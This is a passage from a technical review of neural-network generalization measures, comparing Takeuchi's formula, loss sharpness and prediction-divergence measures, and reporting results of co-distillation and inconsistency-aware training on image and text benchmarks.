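Let $h$ be the curvature of the expected loss at the best possible weight, and let $c$ be the variance of the loss gradient from one example to another. The average gradient over $n$ training examples then has variance $c/n$. This noise shifts the bottom of the training bowl by a random distance with variance $c/(nh^2)$. The shift raises the test loss by ½$h$ times that variance, or $c/(2nh)$. The training loss at the new bottom is lower than at the best weight by the same amount, so the gap is $c/(nh)$. For many weights, the formula becomes

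$$\text{gap}\approx\frac1n\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H^{-1}C\big),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the expected loss and $C$ is the matrix of gradient noise. For a given amount of noise, higher curvature makes the gap *smaller*, because a steeper bowl holds the weights more firmly in place.

Computing $C$ requires the true labels, since each example's gradient depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct class. Take a logistic model with one weight, equal to ln 3, and suppose that half of the inputs are 1 and the other half are 2. The model gives the first class probabilities of 0.75 and 0.9 on these inputs. Here are two possible sets of true labels:

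| | Labels match the probabilities | Labels do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the first class when the input is 1 | 75% | 95% |
| Share in the first class when the input is 2 | 90% | 80% |
| Curvature $h$ | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Gradient noise $c$ | 0.274 | 0.384 |
| Expected gap with 100 training examples | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Local inconsistency for $\rho$ = 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

The best weight is ln 3 in both cases. The inputs, predictions and local inconsistency are also the same, but the gap is 40% larger in the second case.

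The obvious way to avoid needing labels is to replace $C$ with the Fisher matrix, which is what the gradient noise would be if the true labels followed the model's own probabilities. But $H$ is also close to $F$ in a model that fits well, so the formula becomes

$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(F^{-1}F\big)=\frac mn.$$

The formula then reduces to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. For a million weights and 50,000 examples this is 20, whatever the network has learned. (If some eigenvalues are zero, the formula counts only the directions with nonzero eigenvalues.) The information that distinguishes models of the same size was in the difference between $C$ and $F$, which depends on whether the model's probabilities match the true labels. This is much like the calibration that disagreement-based estimates have to assume.

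Retraining on new samples can recover some of this information, because the labels in each sample affect the final weights. In the one-weight setting, the difference between two models trained on separate samples has variance $2c/(nh^2)$. If the Fisher matrix equals the curvature, as it does for logistic models, their average KL divergence is $h/2$ times this variance, or $c/(nh)$, which is exactly Takeuchi's gap. A perturbation of fixed length $\rho$ cannot reproduce this result, because its size does not depend on $c$. The result applies to instability, the disagreement between models trained on different samples, because two runs on the same sample would reach the same weight and have zero divergence.

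### Takeuchi's formula in neural networks

Thomas and colleagues tested the formula with five small models, including fully connected and convolutional networks, on three image datasets, and varied the learning rate, batch size and training set size. They computed $H$ and $C$ on labeled test data and ignored directions with very small curvature. The formula predicted the generalization gap very well, and much better than the trace of the Hessian did. Replacing $H$ with the Fisher matrix made almost no difference, so the curvature can be estimated without labels with little loss of accuracy, but estimating the noise still requires labels.

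In another experiment, a network was trained on 2,000 images of house numbers, with between 0% and 100% of the labels replaced by random ones. The number of weights stayed the same, so a parameter count could not track the change in the generalization gap, but Takeuchi's formula tracked it closely. Local inconsistency is measured without labels, but it might also change with the fraction of random labels, because training on them leads to different weights.

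Neural networks do not generally satisfy the formula's assumptions. Their loss is flat in many directions and has many equally low points, since exchanging hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 5,000 networks to test when the formula still works. Its estimates correlated well with the gap in networks close to the "neural tangent kernel regime", where there are so many weights that each barely moves during training and the outputs depend almost linearly on them. Outside that regime the correlation disappeared, and for one small three-layer network it was negative even when they computed the formula exactly.

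Naganuma and colleagues also tested a measure of curvature that needs no labels, the trace of the Fisher matrix, which determines the effect of random weight changes. In the larger networks, it had no correlation with the gap, and neither did the trace of the Hessian or of the noise matrix. They did not test the largest Fisher eigenvalue, and they trained without data augmentation or batch normalization (a common method of rescaling a network's internal signals), so the result may not apply to the networks that Kim and colleagues used.

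Takeuchi's formula thus cannot prove that local inconsistency fails in ordinary networks, because curvature and gradient noise may happen to rise and fall together there. Kim and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between local inconsistency and the generalization gap in image classifiers, but their theory does not explain it.

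## Is divergence a better guide than sharpness?

Researchers have linked flat loss surfaces to good generalization since the 1990s. The loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for the training data. A model at the bottom of a wide valley should still have a low loss after this shift, while a model in a narrow valley may not. Johnson and Zhang compared sharpness with inconsistency between retrained models, and Kim and colleagues compared it with the local inconsistency of a single model. These divergence measures predicted the generalization gap better than sharpness in most of the tests, but part of their advantage came from using new inputs.

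### Three measures of sharpness

The *worst nearby loss* is the largest increase in loss that any weight change of length at most $\rho$ can cause:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the average loss on the training examples. The other two common measures are the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

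*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) relates sharpness to the Hessian of the loss when $\rho$ is small. At a minimum, the largest increase in loss within distance $\rho$ is about ½$\rho^2$ times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Adding random noise with variance $\rho^2$ to every weight increases the loss by about ½$\rho^2$ times the Hessian's trace on average. The formulas for worst-case and random changes in the predictions are the same, except that they use the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian.

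Away from a minimum, the loss has a slope, so the worst loss within distance $\rho$ is higher than the current loss by approximately $\rho$ times the length of the gradient, whereas KL divergence has no term that grows linearly with $\rho$.

The slope matters for *1-sharpness*, the version Johnson and Zhang used, which is the average increase in loss when the worst change is chosen separately for each example. The loss on a single example usually has a slope even where the average loss has none. Suppose a logistic model gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on an input of length 2. With $\rho$ = 0.1, the worst change raises the loss by 0.02 if the first class is correct and by 0.18 if it is wrong. So 1-sharpness partly measures how badly the model fits the labels.

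### What each measure needs

| Measure | Data | New labels | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst nearby training loss | Training examples | No | One |
| Hessian eigenvalue or trace, training loss | Training examples | No | One |
| Any of these for held-out loss | Held-out examples | Yes | One |
| Local inconsistency | Any unlabeled inputs | No | One |
| Inconsistency or disagreement rate | Unlabeled held-out inputs | No | At least two |
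| Instability | Unlabeled held-out inputs | No | Several, on separate samples |

Measuring the sharpness of the training loss requires only labels that the developer already has. Divergence can also be measured on unlabeled inputs. This matters most when labeled examples are few, because a loss surface computed from 250 images may look quite different from the one for the whole distribution.

### Where loss curvature and label-free curvature part

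The remainder that separates the Hessian from the Fisher matrix has an exact form for cross-entropy loss, which Kim and colleagues derive:

$$H=F+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_k\,(p_{ik}-y_{ik})\,\nabla^2 z_{ik}.$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $k$ on example $i$, $z_{ik}$ is the corresponding raw score, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The labels appear only in the remainder, which is small when the model fits the labels closely and exactly zero when the scores are linear in the weights, as in a logistic model. The remainder also averages to nearly zero over many examples if, for every input, the classes occur with the model's predicted probabilities.

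Confident mistakes make the remainder, the difference between the Hessian and the Fisher matrix, large. For example, suppose a tiny network has two weights and its score for the first class is $w_1w_2x$. When both weights are 1 and $x=3$, it gives the first class a probability of 0.953. The largest Fisher eigenvalue is 0.81 whichever class is correct, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 0.67 if the first class is correct and 3.67 if it is wrong. Because the two cases differ only in the label, no label-free measure can distinguish them.

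So the largest Fisher and Hessian eigenvalues should rank models almost the same way on training data that the networks have nearly fitted. They can differ considerably on new data, where the networks make mistakes, or when training stops early. For instance, Johnson and Zhang's ResNet-50s still misclassified about 10% of their ImageNet training images.

### Ten tests with retrained models

Johnson and Zhang compared inconsistency with sharpness in ten cases, each a combination of dataset, network and way of training. Nine used nearly all the available training data, and two of those nine involved text instead of images. The tenth, on CIFAR-10, used only 4,000 of 50,000 labeled images. Two of the other image datasets were small, with about 11,000 and 7,000 training images.

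Within each case, Johnson and Zhang varied the training objective. They used the standard loss, added a penalty on divergence between two models trained together, trained for low sharpness, or combined the divergence penalty with training for low sharpness. They trained four models per procedure, for 16 or 24 models per case and 208 overall. They then measured each model's inconsistency with others from the same procedure on held-out inputs.

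To score each measure, they rescaled both the measure and the gap in loss to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They fitted a straight line to all the models but one and used it to predict the gap of the model left out. They repeated this for every model and averaged the errors. An error near 1 is very poor, because guessing the mean gap every time would typically be off by about 1 too.

| Case | Inconsistency | 1-sharpness, training | Top Hessian eigenvalue, training | 1-sharpness, held-out | Top Hessian eigenvalue, held-out |
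|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, transformer | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Food photographs, transformer | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Food photographs, MLP-Mixer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds, fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
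| Car models, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI), fine-tuned | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI), fine-tuned | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Food photographs, distilled | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Inconsistency was a better guide to the generalization gap than both measures of training sharpness in all ten cases. In several cases, the models trained for consistency had small gaps but remained fairly sharp. In two, they had much smaller gaps than the models trained for flatness even though they were sharper, so inconsistency reflected an improvement that sharpness did not.

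### Did the new inputs make the difference?

Inconsistency was computed on held-out inputs, while training sharpness was not. A measure might do better just because it uses new data, with or without labels. Johnson and Zhang tested this by also computing sharpness on labeled held-out examples, so that it used more information than inconsistency did.

With this advantage, sharpness had lower error than inconsistency in two cases. The Hessian eigenvalue was slightly better on CIFAR-10 (0.13 against 0.15), and both sharpness measures were better on car models (0.14 and 0.15 against 0.19). Inconsistency still had the lowest error in the other eight cases, though 1-sharpness nearly tied it on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

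Averaged over the ten cases, the error of 1-sharpness falls from 0.59 to 0.41 when sharpness is computed on held-out data instead of training data. Inconsistency has an error of 0.16, so the change of data closes about two fifths of the difference. For the Hessian eigenvalue, the error falls from 0.72 to 0.58, which closes about a quarter. The change of data therefore does not explain most of inconsistency's lower error. Computing sharpness on held-out data is not a practical alternative, because it requires labels, and a developer with held-out labels can measure the generalization gap directly.

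Measuring inconsistency required extra training runs, while each sharpness value came from one model. Some of inconsistency's advantage may come from those runs, and this experiment cannot separate their effect from the benefit of comparing predictions.

Another weakness is that the 16 or 24 models in a case came from only four or six procedures. Models from the same procedure tend to have similar gaps and similar inconsistency, so each case has closer to four or six independent data points than 16 or 24. With four procedures, a meaningless measure has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them all correctly. Such a measure is much less likely to beat training sharpness ten times out of ten, though the cases are not fully independent because they used the same few objectives. Johnson and Zhang acknowledge that limited computing resources restricted the variety of their training procedures, and that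 other measures might also predict the gap.

### The comparison with one model

Kim and colleagues avoid two of these problems in their comparison. Each measure used a single trained model, and they computed all of them on the same 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, so access to new inputs cannot explain any difference between the measures. They call this set unlabeled and do not say which labels they used for the Hessian, but CIFAR-10 has a label for every image.

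They trained a small six-layer convolutional network with 120 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay, using five seeds for each. For the larger WRN28-2, a Wide ResNet, they also varied the learning rate schedule, training length and data augmentation. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and the gap in error.

| Measure | Small network | WRN28-2 |
|---|---|---|
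| Local inconsistency | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hessian trace | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | 0.52 | −0.12 |

On the small network, all three measures order about 76% or 77% of pairs correctly, so dropping the labels makes almost no difference. On WRN28-2, local inconsistency orders 68% correctly, while the trace and the top eigenvalue do slightly worse than guessing. Local inconsistency's $\tau$ of 0.37 on WRN28-2 is well below the 0.83 that inconsistency between retrained models reached on CIFAR-10, although that result came from a different set of models.

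Kim and colleagues suggest that local inconsistency is less sensitive to differences in absolute scale between models. This is hard to reconcile with its definition. For small perturbations, it depends only on the largest Fisher eigenvalue. The largest Hessian eigenvalue on the same inputs differs from this only because the Hessian includes a label-dependent remainder. Either this remainder made the Hessian eigenvalue worse at ranking the models, or the advantage came from how they estimated local inconsistency. Their single search round on WRN28-2 may not have isolated the leading direction, and their perturbations may have been too large for the approximation to hold. Reporting the largest Fisher eigenvalue as a fourth measure would have helped separate these explanations.

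### How groups of models reverse a ranking

Among WRN28-2 models with the same weight decay and augmentation, the Hessian measures correlated positively with the gap. The correlation disappeared only when Kim and colleagues pooled models across these settings.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose three models trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 10, 11 and 12 points. Three models trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and gaps of 4, 5 and 6 points. Sharpness orders the models correctly within each group, but in all nine pairs with one model from each group, the sharper model has the smaller gap. With 6 pairs in the right order and 9 in the wrong order, $\tau$ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

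Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlates mainly with training settings such as the learning rate. Both sharpness and those settings can correlate with better or worse generalization, depending on the task. They examined networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and pretrained image and language models that they fine-tuned. For 56 transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and other regularization, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In several experiments, sharper models consistently did better on data from a different distribution.

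These results are evidence against sharpness, but they don't directly support divergence. Andriushchenko and colleagues ranked models by test error instead of the generalization gap, and inconsistency also correlated negatively with test error in Johnson and Zhang's ImageNet experiments ($\tau$ = −0.20). Like sharpness, inconsistency can fail across groups. Without iterate averaging, it tracked the gap only among procedures with the same learning rate.

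### Why an earlier study favored sharpness

Sharpness did much better in the largest early comparison. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested over 40 measures, and those based on sharpness did best overall. Their main experiment used 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. The settings included depth, width, learning rate and dropout.

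The best sharpness measure was based on the largest weight change that keeps training error at or below 10%, with the change to each weight scaled to that weight's size. Its $\tau$ with the generalization gap was 0.48, compared with −0.18 for the number of weights and −0.54 for a theoretical bound based on the size of each layer's weights.

To guard against the problem of groups, they also changed one setting at a time and averaged the resulting $\tau$ values. A measure based only on a network's depth would have an overall $\tau$ of 0.36 but an average of 0.11. The best sharpness measure averaged 0.52, scoring 0.82 when only depth changed but 0.15 when only dropout did. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) later criticized this kind of evaluation because averages can hide the settings in which a measure fails.

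The study tested only measures that need a single model, so it did not include inconsistency. Its scores are also not directly comparable with Johnson and Zhang's. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues stopped every network at about the same training loss so that the loss itself could not help predict the gap. Johnson and Zhang's first experiments deliberately varied training length, which probably made the gap easier to predict.

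The type of network may explain much of the disagreement about sharpness. The 2019 study used fairly simple convolutional networks on small images, and Kim and colleagues also found that sharpness worked well on such a network. Sharpness failed on their larger residual network with varied augmentation and on the ImageNet transformers.

### The same predictions with different weights

Another weakness of sharpness, shared by local inconsistency, is that it can change when the predictions don't. In the tiny network with score $w_1w_2x$, changing the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) keeps their product at 1, so every prediction, the test error and the gap stay the same. But the score becomes ten times as sensitive to changes in the second weight. The top Fisher eigenvalue is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which rises from 2 to 100.01, a factor of about 50. With $x=3$, the eigenvalue goes from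 0.81 to 40.7. Local inconsistency for a small fixed $\rho$ also rises about 50-fold, and when the first class is correct, the top Hessian eigenvalue rises about 60-fold.

The same trick works in many large networks, where we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing the output. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which discourages such extreme imbalances, but it can cause a related problem in networks with batch normalization. Doubling the weights just before a normalization step leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to those weights by four. Training with different amounts of weight decay can therefore change both sharpness and local inconsistency for reasons unrelated to the predictions.

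Inconsistency, instability and the disagreement rate avoid this problem because they compare only the models' outputs. Rescaling the weights of trained models cannot change these measures if the predictions stay the same.

*Adaptive sharpness* solves this problem for sharpness by measuring each weight's change relative to the weight's size. In the example, changing either weight by 1% changes the score by 1%, whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). Local inconsistency could use the same scaling, but Kim and colleagues define it with ordinary distance.

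Jang and co-authors (2022) proposed a sharpness measure based on information geometry that does not depend on how the weights encode the network's predictions. It considers how much the loss changes relative to the change in the predicted probabilities, instead of the change in the weights. Kim and colleagues note that such measures can require a lot of computation. This approach would not work for local inconsistency, because if we limited perturbations by how far they change the predictions, the largest permitted change would equal the limit for nearly every model. Sharpness can still vary because the loss also depends on the labels.

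However, weight scale does not explain most of the evidence against sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues used adaptive sharpness throughout, and it still failed on the ImageNet transformers. Adaptive sharpness remains sensitive to output scale. Doubling all the raw scores leaves the predicted classes unchanged but makes the model more confident, which can reduce its sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues also divided each input's scores by their standard deviation to remove this effect, but the correlation was still close to zero or negative. Among the divergence measures, only the disagreement rate is unaffected by output scale. Some sensitivity is reasonable when predicting the gap in loss, since greater confidence also changes the loss.

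Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, identify a more basic condition for flatness to imply generalization. Inputs with similar features must have the same label, and the training examples must represent the distribution well. Their measure of a single layer's flatness does not depend on how weights are scaled between layers or neurons, and they report that it correlates more strongly with generalization on CIFAR-10 than earlier flatness measures. Their theory uses the fact that a small change to the layer's weights has the same effect as a small change to the features entering it. A flat model therefore gives similar predictions on inputs whose features are close to those of a training example. These predictions are wrong when the labels differ, so a very flat model can still confuse two breeds of dog that have almost the same features.

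### Curvature where training runs differ

Inconsistency combines the curvature of the predictions with information that sharpness lacks, namely how much the weights differ between training runs in each direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the final weights and the differences are small, inconsistency is approximately

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma F).$$

This generalizes the earlier formula $s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, which assumes the weights scatter equally in all directions. Suppose a network has two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 1. Under one training procedure, the weights have a variance of 0.001 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one, so inconsistency is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. Under another, the variances are swapped, and inconsistency is 1 + 0.001 = 1.001. The curvature is the same in both cases, but the second procedure has about nine times the inconsistency.

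Recent theory on the loss surface also suggests that this combination matters. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, derive an upper bound on the gap that is smaller when the weights vary mostly in flat directions across independent training runs. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with six ResNet-18s per setting, each trained on a different random part of the training data. As the batch size decreased, the actual gap and the new bound both fell, while an earlier bound rose. The new bound also followed the gap when they changed the learning rate, and its values were close to the actual gap.

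The experiment only weakly supports the idea that the direction of the scatter matters. Most of the bound's value came from a term that depends heavily on the gradient of the loss on new data, while the term that multiplies flatness by weight variation contributed very little. The bound also requires labeled validation data, so it cannot replace inconsistency as a label-free estimate.

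## Do models generalize better when trained to diverge less?

In the experiments so far, training procedures whose models diverged less usually had smaller generalization gaps, but a common cause could produce this pattern. On ImageNet, for example, longer training raised both divergence and the gap. To test whether divergence itself matters, researchers have added a penalty on it to the training objective. If test error falls along with divergence, the link probably isn't due only to training settings that affect both. If only divergence falls, then it can change for reasons unrelated to error, so it may be an unreliable estimate of generalization.

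Training that only minimizes divergence can produce a useless model. A model that gives every photograph the same fixed probabilities never diverges from its retrained copies, and its generalization gap is zero on average, but its error is 90% on ten equally common classes. All the methods below therefore keep a loss on labeled examples. Test error is also a better way to judge a penalty than the gap, because the gap can shrink when the model has learned less.

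### Training two models to agree

*Co-distillation*, named in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil et al., 2018), trains two models at the same time and penalizes divergence between their predictions. On advertising data from the company Criteo, it reduced the average difference between two retrained models' predictions by 35%, about as much as averaging two models' outputs did.

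Johnson and Zhang use this version:

1. Start two models from different random weights.
2. Draw a separate batch of labeled examples for each model.
3. Update the first model to reduce its loss on its batch plus $\beta$ times the average KL divergence between the second model's predictions and its own.
4. Update the second model in the same way, with the roles reversed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

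They set $\beta$ to 1. With that value, the penalty amounts to a change in the training labels. Let $p_k$ be the probabilities from the model being updated, $q_k$ those from the other model, and $y_k$ the true label (1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise). Then

$$-\sum_k y_k\ln p_k+\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}=-2\sum_k\frac{y_k+q_k}{2}\ln p_k+\text{constant}.$$

Each model therefore learns to predict the average of the true label and the other model's prediction. If the photograph shows a cat and the other model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, the target for "cat" is 0.85 instead of 1.

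Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, tested a similar method on five image datasets, with a penalty that adds the KL divergences in both directions. They measured disagreement between models from separate runs, because the penalty itself makes two models from the same run agree more. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Test error, ordinary | Test error, co-distilled | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, co-distilled |
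|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 23.4% | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| SVHN | 12.8% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 23.3% | 15.2% | 11.5% |
| iNaturalist (wild species) | 39.0% | 38.4% | 27.0% | 21.7% |

Error fell on all five datasets, but by much less than disagreement. On ImageNet, disagreement fell by a quarter and error by only 3%, both in relative terms.

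Johnson and Zhang added the consistency penalty to methods that were already strong. For Food101, a dataset of food photographs in 101 classes, they fine-tuned a pretrained network with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors flat loss surfaces. Adding the penalty reduced the error from 6.00% to 5.77%. Because the penalty required training two models, they also tried giving the original method twice as many updates, but this did not help.

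On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labeled and 41,000 unlabeled images, the penalty reduced the error from 4.33% to 3.95%. The baseline, Unsupervised Data Augmentation, already penalized a model for giving different predictions on two altered copies of an unlabeled image. In this experiment, Johnson and Zhang had to modify co-distillation to keep the models from getting stuck making vague predictions, a milder form of the constant-output problem. They compared each model's predictions with those produced by a running average of the other model's weights, which tend to be more confident. They skipped images for which the averaged model's top probability was 0.5 or less.

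### Perturbing the weights during training

*Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs only one model. At each step, it estimates which small change to the weights would raise the loss on the current batch the most. It then updates the original weights using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed weights. An adaptive form, ASAM, scales each weight's perturbation to the size of that weight.

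*Inconsistency-aware minimization* (IAM), from Kim and colleagues, instead looks for the weight change that alters the predictions most, usually with one round of the search that they use to measure local inconsistency. It has two forms. IAM-D adds local inconsistency to the loss as a penalty:

$$L(\theta)+\beta S_\rho(\theta).$$

IAM-S minimizes the loss at the perturbed weights, $L(\theta+\delta)$. It needs labels to compute the loss but not to choose $\delta$. Because the search for $\delta$ starts at random, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely. The slope of the loss therefore cancels on average, leaving the loss at the original weights plus a term for its curvature along $\delta$.

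*Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (Cicek and Soatto, 2018) had already proposed minimizing the largest change in a model's outputs within a small distance in weight space, but the algorithm it used was only loosely related to this objective. For each batch, the algorithm moved a random half of the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then updated the other half to lower it. On unlabeled images, the loss was the entropy of the predictions, which is low when a model is confident. Like SAM, this method makes the loss robust to weight changes, but it doesn't compare two sets of predictions. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, its error was 11.98%, compared with 15.42% for ordinary training on the same labeled and unlabeled losses.

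Here are the test errors that Kim and colleagues report for training with all the labels:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | SAM | ASAM | IAM-D | IAM-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.68% | 3.31% | 3.15% | 3.28% | 3.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.17% | 17.63% | 17.15% | 17.16% | 16.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.45% | 4.13% | 4.11% | 4.13% | 4.10% |
| SVHN | 3.82% | 3.47% | 3.24% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.66% | 21.80% | – | 21.36% | 21.72% |
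| ImageNet, small transformer | 33.81% | 32.24% | – | 31.03% | 30.09% |

Both forms of IAM beat ordinary training in every comparison, but their advantage over the sharpness methods is small and uneven. ASAM did best on CIFAR-10, and the differences on Fashion-MNIST are too small to matter. For the four small-image datasets, Kim and colleagues took the lowest test error each run reached at any point and averaged it over three runs. Choosing that point requires test labels, so these figures are somewhat optimistic for every method.

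SAM and IAM need about twice as much computation per step as ordinary training. The extra computation does not explain the ImageNet result, since a ResNet-50 given ordinary training with twice as much computation as IAM-D still had an error of 23.12%. Using three search rounds instead of one lowered IAM-D's error on CIFAR-10 from 3.28% to 2.99%, but each pass through the data took 1.6 times as long.

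### When labels are scarce

IAM-D can compute its penalty on unlabeled images, while SAM flattens the loss, which requires labels. Kim and colleagues compared the methods on training sets with few labels, using each alone and combined with FixMatch, which trains a model on its own confident predictions for unlabeled images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 250 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 2,500 labels | CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels |
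|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.82% | 22.45% | 68.91% | 45.94% |
| SAM | 63.91% | 19.95% | 69.53% | 43.30% |
| IAM-D | 61.77% | 15.07% | 66.98% | 40.02% |
| FixMatch | 6.26% | 4.10% | 32.84% | 22.93% |
| FixMatch with IAM-D | 5.30% | 3.88% | 28.95% | 21.99% |

The first three rows are not a fair comparison, because only IAM-D used the unlabeled images. Its improvement is also small compared with FixMatch's, so penalizing divergence alone is a weak way to use unlabeled data. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both methods used the same images, and IAM-D reduced the error in all four settings. Applying SAM to FixMatch's labeled loss raised the error with 250 labels from 6.26% to 9.90%, perhaps because the loss surface for so few images is unrepresentative.

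### Why do the penalties help?

Training models to diverge less doesn't seem to work just by flattening the loss surface, since in several cases Johnson and Zhang's co-distilled models had small generalization gaps but remained fairly sharp. On Food101, the consistency penalty also helped a model already trained for flatness with SAM.

But lower divergence may not be the cause either. Co-distillation also softens the training labels, which makes models less confident. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that co-distillation reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 15.2 to 11.4 points on CIFAR-100. Lower confidence can shrink the gap in loss without changing any predicted class. For example, if a model misclassifies an image, raising the true class's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the loss on that image from 4.6 to 2.3, even if the prediction stays wrong.

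Softer labels might reduce test error too. In ordinary *distillation*, a "student" model learns from the probabilities of "teacher" models that have finished training, with no penalty on divergence between students. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues distilled two teachers into one student, the error was 5.38% on CIFAR-10 and 23.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.37% and 23.4% for co-distillation. Most of the improvement on these two datasets is therefore possible without penalizing divergence. But distillation also reduced disagreement between separate runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether softer labels or lower divergence reduced the error.

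The best version of IAM penalizes something stricter than local inconsistency, the quantity that Kim and colleagues had correlated with the generalization gap. Local inconsistency uses one weight change for all inputs, but IAM-D worked better when they split each batch into groups of 16 images and found a separate change for each group. With three search rounds, this reduced the CIFAR-100 error from 16.90% to 15.34%, a much larger improvement than the extra rounds had brought.

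### Does divergence still predict error after training has reduced it?

A developer can reduce disagreement without improving the model. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks that disagreed on 8.0% of test images, close to their test error of 8.3%. When they gave every run the same starting weights and data order on a CPU, disagreement fell to zero, but the error was still 8.2%. (On GPUs, tiny differences in the arithmetic still led to 3.7% disagreement.) Disagreement between identical runs can't be used to estimate error, and co-distillation causes a milder form of the same problem.

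Before co-distillation, disagreement on CIFAR-100 was within 0.1 points of test error, but afterwards it was 5.7 points below it. On SVHN, disagreement went from 1.5 points too high to 1.9 points too low, and the shortfall grew on the other three datasets. Disagreement and test error both fell on every dataset, so disagreement still showed the direction of the change, but it no longer estimated the error rate accurately. By Jiang and colleagues' theorem, the 5.7-point shortfall means that the ensemble of co-distilled models has a class-aggregated calibration error of at least 0.057, even though each model's confidence had become more accurate.

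A stronger penalty can reduce disagreement without reducing error. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of small networks to classify molecules and materials. Each network learned from its own random resample of the training data, with a penalty on divergence within the pair, and the final prediction was the pair's average. Across nine datasets, disagreement between separately trained pairs was a median of 65% lower than between single networks, while accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. The drop was partly by design, because they chose the strongest penalty that lowered accuracy by at most 2 points on one development dataset. On that dataset, disagreement fell from 16.1% to 5.7%, while error stayed near 22%.

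The same penalty was far too strong for pretrained models. Accuracy fell by 26 points on a set of bird photographs and by 11 to 18 points on molecules. A penalty one thirtieth as strong preserved accuracy and still reduced disagreement.

Inconsistency has been more reliable for ranking models. Johnson and Zhang's comparisons with sharpness included models trained for consistency, and inconsistency still predicted the gap in loss well. However, those models were all trained with the same moderate penalty. Johnson and Zhang also distilled Food101 models from three kinds of teacher and applied the penalty at different stages. The table gives test error, with inconsistency in parentheses.

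| Where they applied the penalty | Weakest teacher | Middle teacher | Strongest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 15.74% (0.19) | 14.95% (0.21) | 14.61% (0.22) |
| Student only | 14.99% (0.14) | 14.28% (0.15) | 13.89% (0.14) |
| Teacher and student | 14.41% (0.10) | 13.63% (0.12) | 13.06% (0.08) |

For each teacher, error and inconsistency both fell as use of the penalty increased. Across teachers, inconsistency ranks results by error much less reliably. In the first row, error fell with a better teacher while inconsistency rose. Of the 27 pairs of results with different teachers, inconsistency orders 17 correctly and 9 incorrectly, with one tie. Inconsistency can therefore help a developer choose how to apply the penalty, but it may mislead one who also changes the source of the labels.

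There is no comparable evidence for local inconsistency. Kim and colleagues show that IAM-D keeps it lower than ordinary training does, but the models in which they found that it correlates with the generalization gap were all trained in the ordinary way. They do not report whether local inconsistency still ranks models correctly after IAM has minimized it.

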